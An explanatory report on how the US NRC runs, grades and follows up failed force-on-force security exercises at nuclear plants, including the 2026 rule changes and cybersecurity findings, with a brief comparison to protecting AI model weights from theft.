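# Regulatory consequences of failed force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants, and what they suggest for AI developers

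## What a force-on-force exercise is and what counts as failing it

A force-on-force exercise is a mock armed attack on a nuclear site. One team plays the attackers and the site's guards defend against them, both using blanks and laser gear. Inspectors watch whether the attackers reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, tests every operating plant this way. The NRC's five-member governing body is called "the Commission", and the company licensed to operate a plant is called the "licensee".

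Before September 2001, the NRC held these inspections at each site about once every eight years. It suspended them after that month's attacks because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, a mock battle would have distracted guards who were already on their highest alert. The NRC resumed the exercises with a pilot in 2003 and in November 2004 began the current programme, which tests each plant every three years. The Departments of Energy and Defense use the same method, but as of 2020 the NRC knew of no other federal regulator that stages mock attacks on private facilities.

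### The attacker and the target

A plant has to withstand the design basis threat, an attacker whose numbers, equipment and tactics the NRC specifies in advance, rather than every conceivable attack. When Congress told the Commission to revise that threat, it listed points to consider, which are still in the U.S. Code: several coordinated teams, help from several employees inside the plant, suicide attacks, approaches by water and air, and explosives "of considerable size". The Commission had to consider these points but did not have to adopt them. A plant that wins every exercise has shown that it can defeat the attacker defined in the rule, but not that it could defeat a stronger one.

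For power reactors, the threat is radiological sabotage, an attack that damages the reactor or its spent fuel and may release radiation. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 also covers two fuel plants, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, that handle highly enriched uranium. These plants must defend against theft of the uranium as well as sabotage.

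The mock attackers at a reactor go after a target set, which is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause major damage to the reactor core or expose spent fuel. Reactors have backups, so the attackers have to disable everything in the set. Blowing up one pump achieves little if a second pump can do the same job.

### How the inspection runs

NRC inspectors spend two separate weeks at the site. In the first, a planning week, they tour the plant, study the written protective strategy (the licensee's plan for stopping an attack) and play out attacks on a mock-up of the site. They use what they learn to write scenarios that target possible weak points, with technical help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. At the end of the week they give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, the team that will play the attackers, which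 develops each one into a detailed mission.

Once the inspectors have approved the mission, the licensee receives it too, because the licensee has to prepare the schedule of events and the instructions for the controllers, who act as referees. Some of the licensee's staff therefore know the plan of attack in advance. According to an NRC background note from February 2026, the two visits are two weeks apart, increasing to three weeks from 2027. During that interval, the attackers rehearse, and the licensee can object to anything in the scenario that it thinks is unrealistic, too vague, or beyond the design basis threat.

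During the exercise week that follows, the guards and the mock adversary force fight out the scenarios. Inspectors then observe the licensee's own critique and check that each weakness goes into its programme for correcting problems. The plant must stay protected throughout, so the normal guard force remains on duty while a second guard force fights the exercise. Staffing both at once is a large part of the burden on a plant.

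The mock attackers come from the nuclear industry. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, manages one team, and the plant operators Entergy and NextEra manage the other. A licensee may also propose its own team for the NRC to approve.

### Effective, marginal, indeterminate, ineffective

Through 2025, the NRC sorted each exercise into one of four outcomes. To see how the outcomes differed, suppose a plant has a target set with three members: a cooling pump in one building, a second pump in another, and a valve that an operator can open by hand if both pumps stop. The core overheats only if all three are lost.

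- **Effective.** The guards carry out their strategy as the approved plans require. They stop the attackers at the inner fence, and nobody touches a pump.
- **Marginal.** The attackers get a simulated charge onto the first pump, and the guards stop them on the way to the second. Part of the target set has gone, but the core still has cooling.
- **Ineffective.** The attackers destroy both pumps and hold the corridor that leads to the valve. The whole target set has gone.
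- **Indeterminate.** The guards win, but only because a controller wrongly ruled half the attackers dead. Or they win by leaving their posts and fighting in a way that neither the site's strategy nor their training provided for.

The NRC gives a win by improvised tactics as an example of an indeterminate result, because the exercise tests whether the licensee's strategy works and such a win doesn't show that it does. Serious failures in controlling the exercise are another example.

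The NRC's wording for 2025 was looser than the invented case suggests. It described an ineffective exercise as one in which the licensee did not demonstrate effective implementation of its protective strategy, and it did not mention target sets. The threshold of losing a complete target set is implied by the definition of "marginal", which covers exercises where the licensee lost some elements of a set but prevented the loss of all of them.

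In January 2026 the NRC stopped using the rating "marginal". It had previously counted these near misses separately in its yearly statistics, with one in 2025 against two ineffective exercises. Under the new definitions, an exercise was "ineffective" only if the attackers destroyed or compromised every component of the selected target set, and "effective" if the strategy protected that set. "Indeterminate" kept its meaning. The plant that loses one pump out of three has clearly not had an ineffective exercise. By elimination it has presumably had an effective one, although the definition does not deal with partial loss.

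An exercise fails, in the plain sense of the word, when its result is ineffective. A marginal result was a warning, and an indeterminate result does not show whether the plant's defense was effective.

### What the law requires

The duty to hold these exercises comes from section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2210d), which Congress added in 2005. The section is short and does not include much of what people assume is law in this area.

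The Commission must evaluate security at least once every three years at the classes of facility it considers appropriate, to assess whether the private guard force can defend against the design basis threat. The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate that threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commission must also "mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results", but only as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate".

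The section's only sentence on failure states that the Commission "shall ensure that an affected licensee corrects those material defects in performance" that adversely affect the guards' ability to defend against the threat. The section does not define "material", set a pass mark, a deadline for correction or a penalty, or require a plant to stop operating. The NRC can fine licensees and suspend licences, but those powers come from its general enforcement authority.

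The section also allows the Commission to suspend an evaluation that would compromise security at a site under a heightened threat level. At least once a year, the Commission must report to one committee in each house of Congress, in classified and unclassified versions, on the results of each evaluation and "any relevant corrective action taken by a licensee".

The conflict-of-interest clause has had the most practical effect on the format. The NRC counts three safeguards under it: an independent mock adversary force, standard laser equipment that the NRC supplies, and scenarios that the NRC writes with little input from the licensee. The industry manages the adversary teams, so they are not fully independent, and the NRC relies on its inspectors and special-operations advisers to watch for bias. None of the three safeguards operates when the NRC only observes an exercise that the licensee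 runs, as the Commission plans to do after 2028.

### Which rules applied when

Because the statute settles so little, the NRC can change most of the programme by its own decision, and it did so twice in 2026. On 1 January it cut the number of exercises and introduced the three outcomes. The second change began when King (2026), writing as the NRC's executive director for operations in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, asked the Commission to drop the words "effective" and "ineffective", which he said had created a "win or lose" mindset. The Commission agreed in April, and Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded its decision that the description of outcomes should be about learning and correcting weaknesses. The new inspection procedure appeared in June, and the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process*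 (2026), effective 1 July, lists the old one as retired.

| Period | NRC-run exercises per three-year inspection | Who writes the scenario | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 31 December 2025 | Two (three before 2014) | NRC | Effective, marginal, indeterminate, ineffective |
| 1 January to 30 June 2026 | One | NRC | Effective, indeterminate, ineffective |
| From 1 July 2026 | One | NRC, or the licensee with NRC approval | No formal outcome, under the approved proposal |

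Under all three sets of rules the NRC has also observed an exercise that the licensee runs itself, a practice that dates from 2014.

The July rules change the test as well as the label. A licensee can write its own scenario from the target sets, directions of attack and features of the design basis threat that the NRC provides, then submit it for approval. A scoring method limits how many features of the threat one scenario may combine. King also told the Commission that the staff would stop acting out certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through unattended openings (narrow passages that cross a security boundary). The staff would assess those tactics by other means. He conceded that people might conclude the exercises no longer test the full threat. Results from before and after July 2026 would be hard to compare even if the NRC still published them in the old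 form.

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) separately proposed replacing prescriptive physical security requirements in the underlying regulations with performance-based ones, and it took comments until 27 July. A proposed rule does not bind licensees until the agency adopts it.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

Force-on-force exercises are part of the Reactor Oversight Process, the system through which the NRC inspects and rates operating plants. Security is one of the seven areas of performance, or "cornerstones", that the system covers. The NRC's inspection procedure *Security* (2026) gives the aim of this cornerstone as "reasonable assurance" that a plant's layered defences can protect against the design basis threat. The NRC rates plants using performance indicators, which are figures that licensees report each quarter, and findings, which are failures that a licensee could have foreseen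 and prevented and that inspectors consider important enough to record. Each finding gets a colour, from Green (very low significance) through White and Yellow to Red (high). The NRC then uses a table called the Action Matrix to set its level of response based on a plant's findings and indicators. The response can go as far as an order to shut the plant down. Until the July 2026 change, a failed exercise entered this system as a Green finding. The system doesn't cover the two uranium fuel plants, whose violations the NRC rates on a separate scale of severity levels, from I (the most serious) to IV.

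### Model weights

AI developers have a different kind of asset to guard, model weights, which are the numbers that store what an AI model has learned. A large model has many billions of weights, but they fit on ordinary storage drives. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training and without the developer watching, and can train it further to remove its safeguards.

Losing a force-on-force exercise does no damage to the plant, because the explosives are simulated, and the licensee can post more guards the same night. By contrast, a developer whose model weights are stolen can change every password and rebuild its network, but this protects only later models. It cannot retrieve or disable the stolen copy, and even if the police seize a machine holding the weights, they cannot be sure that there is no second copy elsewhere.

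Sabotaging a reactor and stealing model weights are both irreversible, but after a failed test, only the AI developer has to consider that a real attack may already have succeeded. When mock attackers disable a target set, everyone still knows that no real attacker got there first, because the core is intact. Even after a theft, an inventory can reveal that uranium is missing. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so if government testers manage to extract a developer's weights, someone else may have done the same a month earlier without anyone noticing, and no repair to the defences would recover that model.

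## Compensatory measures and corrective action after a failure

A licensee that fails a force-on-force exercise has to protect against the weakness immediately and repair it later. The NRC calls the temporary protection a compensatory measure and the lasting repair a corrective action. If a gate no longer locks, posting a guard beside it is a compensatory measure and installing a new lock is a corrective action.

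A hypothetical case shows how compensatory measures and corrective action work together. A licensee puts up a storage building inside the plant's fence. The building stops guards in one tower from seeing or firing on the strip of ground behind it, and the security staff do not notice. In the next exercise, the mock attackers come along that strip, destroy both cooling pumps and hold the corridor an operator would have used to reach a valve and open it by hand. They have disabled the whole target set, so the exercise is ineffective.

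### The first day

Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 73 (reproduced on FindLaw) requires a documented critique after every exercise. Participants must identify failings in "performance, plans, equipment or strategies", and the remedy depends on which of these let the attackers through. Retraining can help if a tower guard was looking the wrong way, but not if the attackers crossed ground that nobody could have seen from any post.

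The normal guard force took no part in the exercise, but it follows the same protective strategy and has the same blind strip, so the licensee puts an armed guard behind the building that day. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or four people working 42 hours each, not counting leave, illness and training.

According to the NRC's report to Congress for 2025, licensees take compensatory measures after an exercise "when appropriate", while they plan and carry out the long-term repair. Under that wording, a licensee could conclude that it needs no temporary measure.

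### The rule on compensatory measures

The binding text is paragraph (o) of 10 CFR 73.55, the main security regulation for power reactors. The version in force in July 2026, in the eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), has only three sentences:

- **Trigger.** The licensee must identify measures to compensate for "degraded or inoperable equipment, systems, and components".
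- **Standard.** The measures must protect the plant as well as the failed equipment did before it failed.
- **Timing.** The licensee must put the measures in place within "specific time frames" that its security plans describe and that are short enough to meet the plant's general security requirements.

The time frames set how soon a measure must start, but not how long it may last. Licensees must protect their security plans from disclosure, so outsiders cannot see how many minutes or hours a particular plant has to start a measure.

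Paragraph (o) applies when equipment breaks, not when a plant loses an exercise. A failed camera plainly qualifies, and a guard who watches the same ground may be an equivalent substitute. In the invented case, the tower is standing and every camera works, but the plan leaves the strip unprotected. The equivalence standard is also little help, because the strip had no protection before the exercise and the licensee could meet the standard by doing nothing.

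Paragraph (b) of the same regulation fits the case better. It requires the licensee to maintain "at all times" the ability to detect, assess, intercept and stop attackers up to the design basis threat. A licensee that knew about the blind strip and left it open would struggle to show that it still had that ability. Under paragraph (b), the extra post must be good enough to help defeat the attacker, however poor the earlier protection was.

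The NRC's staff had to deal with this uncertainty after the Commission ordered a review of the force-on-force programme in February 2014. In its response, SECY-14-0088, the staff undertook, among other things, to send licensees a notice clarifying when it expected compensatory measures. Way (2016), a senior adviser in the NRC's security office, reported in the presentation *Force on Force* that the staff had found some licensees applying immediate compensatory measures that the NRC's regulations and guidance did not require. The title of the planned notice listed "protective strategy deficiencies" separately from degraded or inoperable equipment, which suggests that the staff also saw a flawed plan and a broken camera as different cases. The staff intended to publish the notice for comment in February 2016.

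The licensees' caution is understandable, since an unnecessary guard costs money but a missing one might lead to a finding or, worse, a successful attack.

### Who decides that the cover is equivalent

Under paragraph (o), the licensee chooses both the compensatory measures and the criteria for them, and does not have to wait for the NRC's approval. A licensee replacing a required security measure with an alternative under paragraph (r), however, must first submit a technical analysis and obtain the Commission's approval. Waiting for approval of compensatory measures would leave an approach to the reactor open in the meantime, but letting the licensee choose them means that the company judging whether one guard is enough also pays for the guards. The NRC still approves the security plans in advance and can inspect the detailed procedures and the measures afterwards.

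Equivalence is also hard to measure. A guard who replaces a camera can shoot back, but he also gets tired and can be killed by the attackers. In *Methodology for Risk Informed Assessment of Physical Security Compensatory Measures*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, Yadav (2026) criticised current methods of assessing physical security as static and limited to "success" or "fail". Such a method may show that the defenders still win with a guard in place of the camera, but not how much of their margin they have lost.

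Neither 73.55 nor Appendix B requires NRC inspectors to stay until the temporary measure is in place. The NRC's public guidance says only that deficiencies are "promptly reviewed and properly addressed". The detailed inspection procedure in use in 2025 was not public, so it may have contained a stricter instruction. A licensee that posts a guard the same day will often do so while the exercise inspectors are still on site, and the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plants, could check the post later.

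Wording that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would require a licensee to notify the agency within eight hours of discovering certain uncompensated weaknesses. This duty would apply if the licensee had missed its deadline to compensate for the weakness and the weakness could let an unauthorised person or contraband into a protected part of the site.

### The lasting repair

Each plant has a corrective action programme, in which staff record problems, look for causes, assign repairs and track them to completion. The programme covers equipment faults, such as leaking valves, as well as security weaknesses, such as blind spots. Under Appendix B, failings from an exercise that weaken the protective strategy "shall be entered into the licensee's corrective action program" to ensure "timely corrections". Paragraph (b)(10) of 73.55 also requires the licensee to use the programme to prevent failures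 from recurring. Neither provision sets a specific deadline for corrections.

In the invented case, the licensee makes an entry the next morning. It considers moving the tower or building a new fighting position, but chooses a barrier that will delay attackers until the existing guards can reach them. Design, purchase and construction take five months. The licensee then tests the barrier, changes its written strategy and withdraws the extra post, which by then has used about 3,600 hours of guard time.

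The NRC checks such repairs by sampling. Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), an inspection procedure that took effect on 1 September, inspectors follow up seven to nine selected issues at each site every year. A team, usually of two people, also reviews the whole system every three years. The issues come from every area of the plant, so a security barrier competes for attention with pumps, pipes and radiation monitors. (After a failed exercise, the NRC may also review the repair as part of its retest.)

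For the issues they select, inspectors can ask whether the repair addresses the cause and whether the same problem exists elsewhere. If the licensee has postponed the work, inspectors can ask whether it evaluated the delay and arranged protection in the meantime. The procedure lists repeated, unevaluated delays as a warning sign when they leave an "uncompensated safety or security risk".

The security rule the NRC proposed in June 2026 would leave paragraph (o) as it is but change several provisions around it.

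| Subject | In force in July 2026 | Proposed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory measures at reactors, 73.55(o) | Equivalent protection, within time frames described in the security plans | Same wording |
| Failings found in exercises, Appendix B | "shall be entered into the licensee's corrective action program" | "must be addressed" |
| Each guard's part in the licensee's own practice | One force-on-force exercise a year and one drill a quarter | One exercise every three years and two drills a year |
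| Temporary measures in place of timely repair | No express ban in 73.55(o) | Still none for reactors; a ban for sites holding certain nuclear material of moderate strategic significance |

The proposed change to Appendix B may matter less than it seems, because the NRC said that licensees would continue to correct such failings through the corrective action programme. But a licensee could read "addressed" as permission to settle a problem informally, and a problem with no entry in the programme is harder for inspectors to sample. These entries have also become more important since the July 2026 changes, because the exercise itself no longer ends in a formal result. If each guard took part in fewer exercises, there would be fewer chances to discover that a repair doesn't work.

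### Whether the reactor has to shut down

Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, 73.55 and Appendix B all require the weakness behind a failed exercise to be corrected, but none makes the failure grounds for shutting down the reactor. The NRC can order a shutdown only through a separate enforcement decision. According to the NRC, every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a Green finding, which calls for no further regulatory action once the licensee has corrected the deficiency.

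A plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, give the operator a fixed time to restore certain safety equipment, such as pumps and generators. If the operator misses the deadline, it normally has to shut the reactor down. No equivalent deadline applies to fixing a security weakness that an exercise has exposed. The licensee has a deadline for covering a broken alarm, but paragraph (o) does not require a shutdown if a guard is still substituting for the alarm a year later.

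Regulators have practical reasons to let the plant keep running. The exercise has damaged nothing, and the normal guard force is still at its posts. Many weaknesses involve a single door or approach, which the licensee can cover within hours. Shutting down would also remove only part of the danger, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops and still needs cooling, and the spent fuel stays on the site. The guards would still have to defend much the same equipment, while the plant would produce no electricity.

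This reasoning holds only if the temporary measures restore the plant's ability to defeat the design basis threat. If the attackers won because the guard force was too small or too slow everywhere, one more post would not do that, and the licensee would be in breach of paragraph (b) for as long as the weakness lasted. The regulation does not prescribe an automatic shutdown even then, so the NRC would have to decide whether to order one.

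### Where the arrangement breaks down

A temporary guard post can become permanent. Paragraph (p) of 73.55 lets a licensee suspend security measures in an emergency or dangerous weather but requires it to restore them "as soon as conditions permit". Paragraph (o) has no equivalent line about ending a compensatory measure. The general duty of timely correction still applies, but each delay to the barrier can look reasonable when a guard is already watching the area. In June 2026 the NRC proposed a stricter rule for sites with material of moderate strategic significance, which would forbid compensatory measures "in lieu of performing timely repair". Plants keep details of their weaknesses secret, so the public cannot tell how often a temporary measure lasts for years.

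The people who staff the post get tired. Yadav puts security at nearly 20% of the workforce at several plants, so extra posts are expensive to fill. In the invented case, if the licensee does not hire anyone, the existing guards must cover four people's worth of work in overtime. Federal rules limit working hours, but a guard within those limits can still be less alert at four in the morning after months of extra shifts. The post may therefore no longer provide equivalent protection by the twentieth week, even if it did in the first. The NRC's June proposal would also end licensees' annual fatigue reports to the agency, which would make a gradual decline harder to notice from outside.

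The repair may also fit the scenario too closely. In the invented case, the barrier closes the strip behind the storage building, and the same attackers would probably lose if they came the same way again. But the strip was open because the building's planners did not ask the security staff what it would block. Unless that changes, the next building or parked trailer can open another gap, which the licensee may not find until another exercise. A repair aimed at the cause would require a security review before anyone alters the site.

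Inspectors who follow the NRC's corrective action procedure are supposed to look for this difference, but the procedure lets a licensee match the depth of its analysis to the significance of the problem. If the licensee treats a lost exercise as minor, it may stop its analysis at the missing barrier.

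## How the NRC grades a failed exercise

The NRC's grade for a lost exercise affects how hard anyone looks for the cause, because a licensee may match the depth of its analysis to the significance of the problem. Inspectors determine the grade, which is a colour, by answering a series of questions in a written procedure called the significance determination process. The colours range from Green (very low significance) to Red (high). Between them are White and Yellow, which the NRC defined in 2021 as low to moderate and substantial significance, respectively.

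Force-on-force exercises have had their own form of this procedure since 2005. The version that took effect on 1 January 2026, the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), is Part II of Appendix E to chapter 0609 of the agency's inspection manual. Under Part II, the only grade an ineffective exercise can receive is Green.

### From the exercise to the colour

Inspectors begin with an "issue of concern", which can be anything they saw that looks wrong, and work through these steps:

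1. They ask whether the issue is a performance deficiency, a preventable failure to meet a requirement or the licensee's own standard, and whether it is more than minor. An issue that passes both tests becomes a finding.
2. They ask whether the finding concerns the licensee's performance in the exercise. If it doesn't, they leave Part II and turn to Part I, the baseline security significance determination process. A mistake in the plant's list of target sets goes to Part I even if inspectors discover it during the exercise week.
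3. If the exercise was effective but the licensee's performance had deficiencies, they grade those deficiencies under Part I.
4. If the exercise was indeterminate, they also grade any deficiencies under Part I, and they choose a re-visit action, which is the follow-up the NRC requires.
5. If the exercise was ineffective, the finding is Green, and a re-visit action follows.

How the licensee lost does not affect the last step. A plant that lost by a few seconds because a radio failed would get the same Green finding as one that lost because its guards never reached their positions.

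The rule can also give a licensee a worse grade for stopping the attackers than for failing to stop them. Suppose a guard leaves his post during the exercise. If his colleagues stop the attackers anyway, inspectors grade the lapse under Part I, where a serious deficiency can be rated above Green. If the plant loses the whole target set because of the lapse, the finding is Green. Most small lapses would probably be Green either way, so the difference may seldom matter.

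The same steps apply if the plant loses again in a retest. Inspectors may consider whether poor repairs contributed to the second loss before they decide its significance, but Part II has no higher colour for them to assign. The only exception is a short provision that lets managers in the NRC's security office "exercise discretion to further evaluate" flaws in a protective strategy that the procedure does not capture.

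### What the baseline process can reach

The current Part I is the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), in effect since 9 July. It has separate tools for missing nuclear material, carelessly handled security documents and unattended openings, and a general flowchart for everything else.

The flowchart combines two ratings. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026), inspectors first rate how easily an attacker could discover and exploit the weakness, on a scale from I to III. They then rate its effect on the plant's protection as low, medium or high, and read the colour off a matrix. A fault in the licensee's training or procedures generally counts as more exploitable than one guard's mistake, because an attacker who watches the site can predict it. A weakness also becomes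 more exploitable the longer it lasts. If several criteria apply, inspectors average the levels, so a factor that makes the weakness hard to exploit can offset one that makes it easy.

The specialised tools show how far a grade can rise without any mock attack:

- Nuclear material that is still missing after seven days, with no reasonable prospect of finding it, is a Yellow finding.
- An opening that leads in from outside the fence can reach Yellow if few barriers stand between it and a complete target set.
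- A booklet listing the plant's target sets, left for more than an hour on a desk in an unlocked building outside the protected area, is a White finding.

The NRC can therefore give a more severe grade to an hour's carelessness with the booklet than to an exercise in which mock attackers disabled a target set listed in it. One argument for this is that a real adversary could have read the booklet, while the damage in the exercise was simulated. But the weakness that let the mock attackers through was also real, and it had usually existed for much longer than an hour.

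Under Part I, inspectors cannot combine several deficiencies into one of greater significance, so ten Green findings stay Green. If the ordinary tools are inadequate, inspectors can consult a senior risk analyst, hold a planning meeting of a review panel, and then use Appendix M, which relies on qualitative judgement. The NRC expects such cases to be rare and describes them as "significant and substantive failures" to implement a protective strategy that can defend against the design basis threat. A badly lost exercise could fit that description.

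The baseline process has just changed. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, covering April to September 2025, describes a review of Part I that began in 2024 and aimed to make its application more consistent. The staff held four public meetings between March 2024 and February 2025. In October 2025, as King noted, they sent the Commission their recommendations in SECY-25-0087.

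The July 2026 edition differs from its predecessor in at least two ways. Under the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2022), inspectors had to decide that a deficiency was more than minor before they could use Part I. Now they use Part I for every security deficiency, and decide whether it is minor as part of that process, using criteria that depend on the subject. For example, an unattended opening is more than minor if an attacker could exploit it and the licensee had not protected it sufficiently. The NRC has also dropped inspectors' scoring worksheets, which had given inconsistent results for some kinds of weakness. The revision notes for the July technical basis do not mention SECY-25-0087, so they do not show how much of that paper the Commission accepted.

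### Four versions in twenty years

The NRC issued its first Appendix E for grading security failures in April 2000 and replaced it ten months later, after finding it "incompatible with assessing the significance of inspection findings". The revision history in the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) also records a March 2001 correction to the first line of the new flowchart, which had "green" typed instead of "white".

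The separate procedure for force-on-force exercises followed in July 2005, eight months after the current programme began. The NRC has rewritten or revised it three times:

| Version | What the NRC changed |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | First issue |
| July 2012 | Better screening tools for failed exercises, and criteria for marginal ones |
| January 2014 | Whole document revised to match changes in the exercise programme |
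| September 2025 | Complete rewrite for one NRC-run exercise instead of two |

The 2012 version came a year after the Commission decided to put security findings back into the Action Matrix. The Commission had assessed security separately from other areas of plant performance since 2004.

It is hard to establish whether a lost exercise could once receive a higher grade, because the NRC restricted the procedure to official use until the 2025 rewrite. According to the NRC's basis document for the security cornerstone, the Commission also had the agency withhold the nature of security findings and how many were graded above Green.

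Two public clues suggest that the NRC did not always grade failures Green. King listed the number of exercises and the treatment of violations associated with their outcomes among the most significant changes to the programme since 2004, which implies that the NRC once handled a loss differently. The 2012 revision gave inspectors better tools for screening failures, which they would hardly need if every failure received the same colour. But the tools might have had another purpose, such as deciding what kind of retest to hold.

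There is better evidence for when the NRC stopped giving higher grades in practice. Every finding has been Green since at least 2018. An undated draft of the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* already includes the automatic Green, and it must be later than October 2018 because it implements a Commission decision from that month. The draft allowed a lighter follow-up for some losses than the final version does, but the grade is the same in both.

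The NRC graded failed exercises Green for years before it published a rule making that grade automatic. The 2014 version may already have contained the rule, or it may have allowed higher grades that no failure after 2017 received. The public documents do not show which, or give a date for the change.

### The change of 2026

The reform that followed in 2026 changes the first step of the procedure. Under the proposal that King sent to the Commission in February, losing an exercise would no longer be a performance deficiency on its own. Without a performance deficiency, there is no finding for the NRC to assign a colour to. The NRC also would not issue a violation for the loss.

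Inspectors would still assess "other deficiencies" they noticed during the exercise, and the licensee would still enter weaknesses in its corrective action programme. One reason King gave was that artificial features of an exercise, such as simulations and time-outs, can distort the result. He estimated that the change would save about two hours of paperwork per case.

The Commission's answer of 2 April is less specific. Safford recorded its approval for "revising how exercise outcomes are characterized" but did not mention performance deficiencies, findings or colours. The Commission expressly rejected another part of the proposal, a return to two exercises per inspection, so it probably accepted the rest as the staff had written it. It also told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they saw significant declines in licensees' performance, but did not define a significant decline.

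It is unclear whether Part II still applies. The NRC's documents from the summer of 2026 point in different directions:

- The NRC's *Change Notice 26-026* (2026), dated 5 June, introduced the new force-on-force inspection procedure, number 71130.17. Its column for deleted documents is empty.
- Exhibit 17 of the NRC's basis document, issued on 7 July, sets out the purpose and frequency of the new inspection but has nothing on how to grade the result.
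- The parent text of Appendix E, which the NRC reissued on 9 July, names Parts I, III and IV and omits Part II. A stray reference to force-on-force survives in its section on appeals, and the revision note doesn't mention a withdrawal.
- The technical basis that the NRC issued on the same day describes Appendix E as having three parts. In the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2022) it had four.
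- The NRC's *Inspection Manual Table of Contents* (2026), current to 28 August, still lists Part II with its September 2025 date.

The NRC has most likely stopped using Part II for reactors without formally withdrawing it. It is also possible that the contents list is correct and the omission in July was an editorial mistake. The public documents are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

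Part II's status may make little difference to the grade, because Part II assigns Green to a finding, and under the approved proposal a lost exercise never becomes a finding. Its status matters more for the retest, because the NRC also used Part II to require a new exercise after a loss.

### One failure under three sets of rules

One example of the changes in practice is the plant that lost an exercise because its new storage building hid a strip of ground. Suppose that in the same week the inspectors also find a drainage pipe, wide enough to crawl through, that runs from outside the fence to near the pumps and has no grille or alarm. The mock attackers never used it.

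| Rules | The lost exercise | The drainage pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ineffective, with a Green finding, like every loss since 2018 | Baseline process, with a grade above Green possible |
| January to June 2026 | Ineffective, and Green by published rule | Baseline process, with a grade above Green possible |
| From July 2026 | No formal outcome and no finding for the loss itself | Baseline process, with a grade above Green possible |

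The treatment of the pipe barely changes. In all three periods it could earn a higher grade than the attack that succeeded.

The blind strip is harder to classify. The licensee put up a building without checking what it would hide, which looks like a separate performance deficiency. But in early 2026 inspectors would have struggled to grade it above Green, because the plant lost the exercise because of the strip, and under Part II any finding "related to ineffective exercise performance" was Green.

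If Part II no longer applies, that limit does not apply either. Inspectors could record the blind strip as a separate deficiency and take it through the baseline flowchart. The strip would probably rate as highly exploitable because the building is visible from outside, it has stood for months, and the cause was a missing review rather than one guard's mistake. The strip also led to a complete target set, which suggests a high impact. A White finding or worse is conceivable, and Appendix M is available if the flowchart does not fit.

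The July rules could therefore treat this licensee more leniently or more severely than before, depending on how inspectors frame what they saw. If they regard the blind strip only as the reason the exercise was lost, the licensee gets no finding and records the problem in its own corrective action programme. If they write it up separately, the grade could be higher than the old rules allowed. Leniency seems more likely, because the reform was meant to move exercises away from findings.

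Another plant might lose an exercise only because its guards were slow that day, with no faulty procedure or blocked view involved. Inspectors would then have less to write up separately. Until June, that plant would have received a Green finding, but now it may receive none.

### Cybersecurity findings

The NRC grades weaknesses in a plant's digital defences under Part IV of the same appendix. The current version, *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), took effect on 18 May. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-021* (2026) records that the revision changed how minor issues are screened and lifted the restriction on public access.

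In a cybersecurity inspection, inspectors compare the plant's digital systems with its approved cybersecurity plan rather than staging a mock attack, and they grade each deficiency by what an attacker could do with it. According to the NRC's technical basis, they first ask whether a real cyberattack has already harmed a function that matters for safety, security or emergency response. If one has, the deficiency goes to detailed evaluation, where higher grades of significance are possible. If not, the deficiency is of very low significance when nobody could exploit it, or when the licensee could detect an attack, respond and limit the damage effectively.

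Deficiencies that remain go to one of three decision trees:

- For reactor safety, the grade depends on how hard it would be to keep the reactor safe. A flaw that could cut off outside electricity ranks below one that could remove every means of shutting the reactor down safely.
- For security, inspectors use the general flowchart in Part I, because a hacked alarm leaves the same gap as a broken one.
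- For emergency response, the finding is Green unless a real attack disabled an important function during an emergency or an emergency exercise.

Under the security branch, inspectors can grade a software flaw above Green from analysis alone if it would let an intruder switch off the cameras along one approach to the reactor. Yet if mock attackers had used that approach and disabled a target set in a force-on-force exercise in early 2026, the finding for the lost exercise would have been only Green.

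The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) counted 339 cybersecurity performance deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025, more than in any other area of security. They involved 73 different controls, or required protective measures. The industry template that 54 of the 55 operating plants use for their cybersecurity plans has 147 controls.

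Some of these findings may reflect confusion as much as weak defences. Licensees told the auditors that guidance was unclear and that inspectors judged the same controls differently. The auditors accompanied one inspection and saw the licensee and inspectors repeatedly discuss how to evaluate particular controls. Inspectors also wanted more worked examples, but the NRC had not updated its examples of minor issues since November 2023. Eight of the NRC's 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors had less than a year's experience.

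A finding can also change after the inspectors leave the site. NRC staff discuss every cybersecurity inspection at an internal meeting, the Cyber Security Issues Forum, to keep grading consistent across the country. The regional office that carried out the inspection may then change a finding's severity or drop it. The inspection procedure does not explain the forum's role, so a licensee may not understand why a finding was downgraded or dropped.

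The auditors still judged the programme "fundamentally robust and adaptive". They made nine recommendations, including clearer guidance on controls and an explanation of how the forum can affect findings. They also warned that the NRC's plans to abolish its list of minor examples and revise the grading process might give the forum more to debate.

These problems make the 339 deficiencies a poor measure of how secure the plants are. Later totals will also be hard to compare with that figure. In 2026 the NRC began inspecting each plant's cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, which cuts inspections from 27 a year to 19 and could by itself reduce the number of findings.

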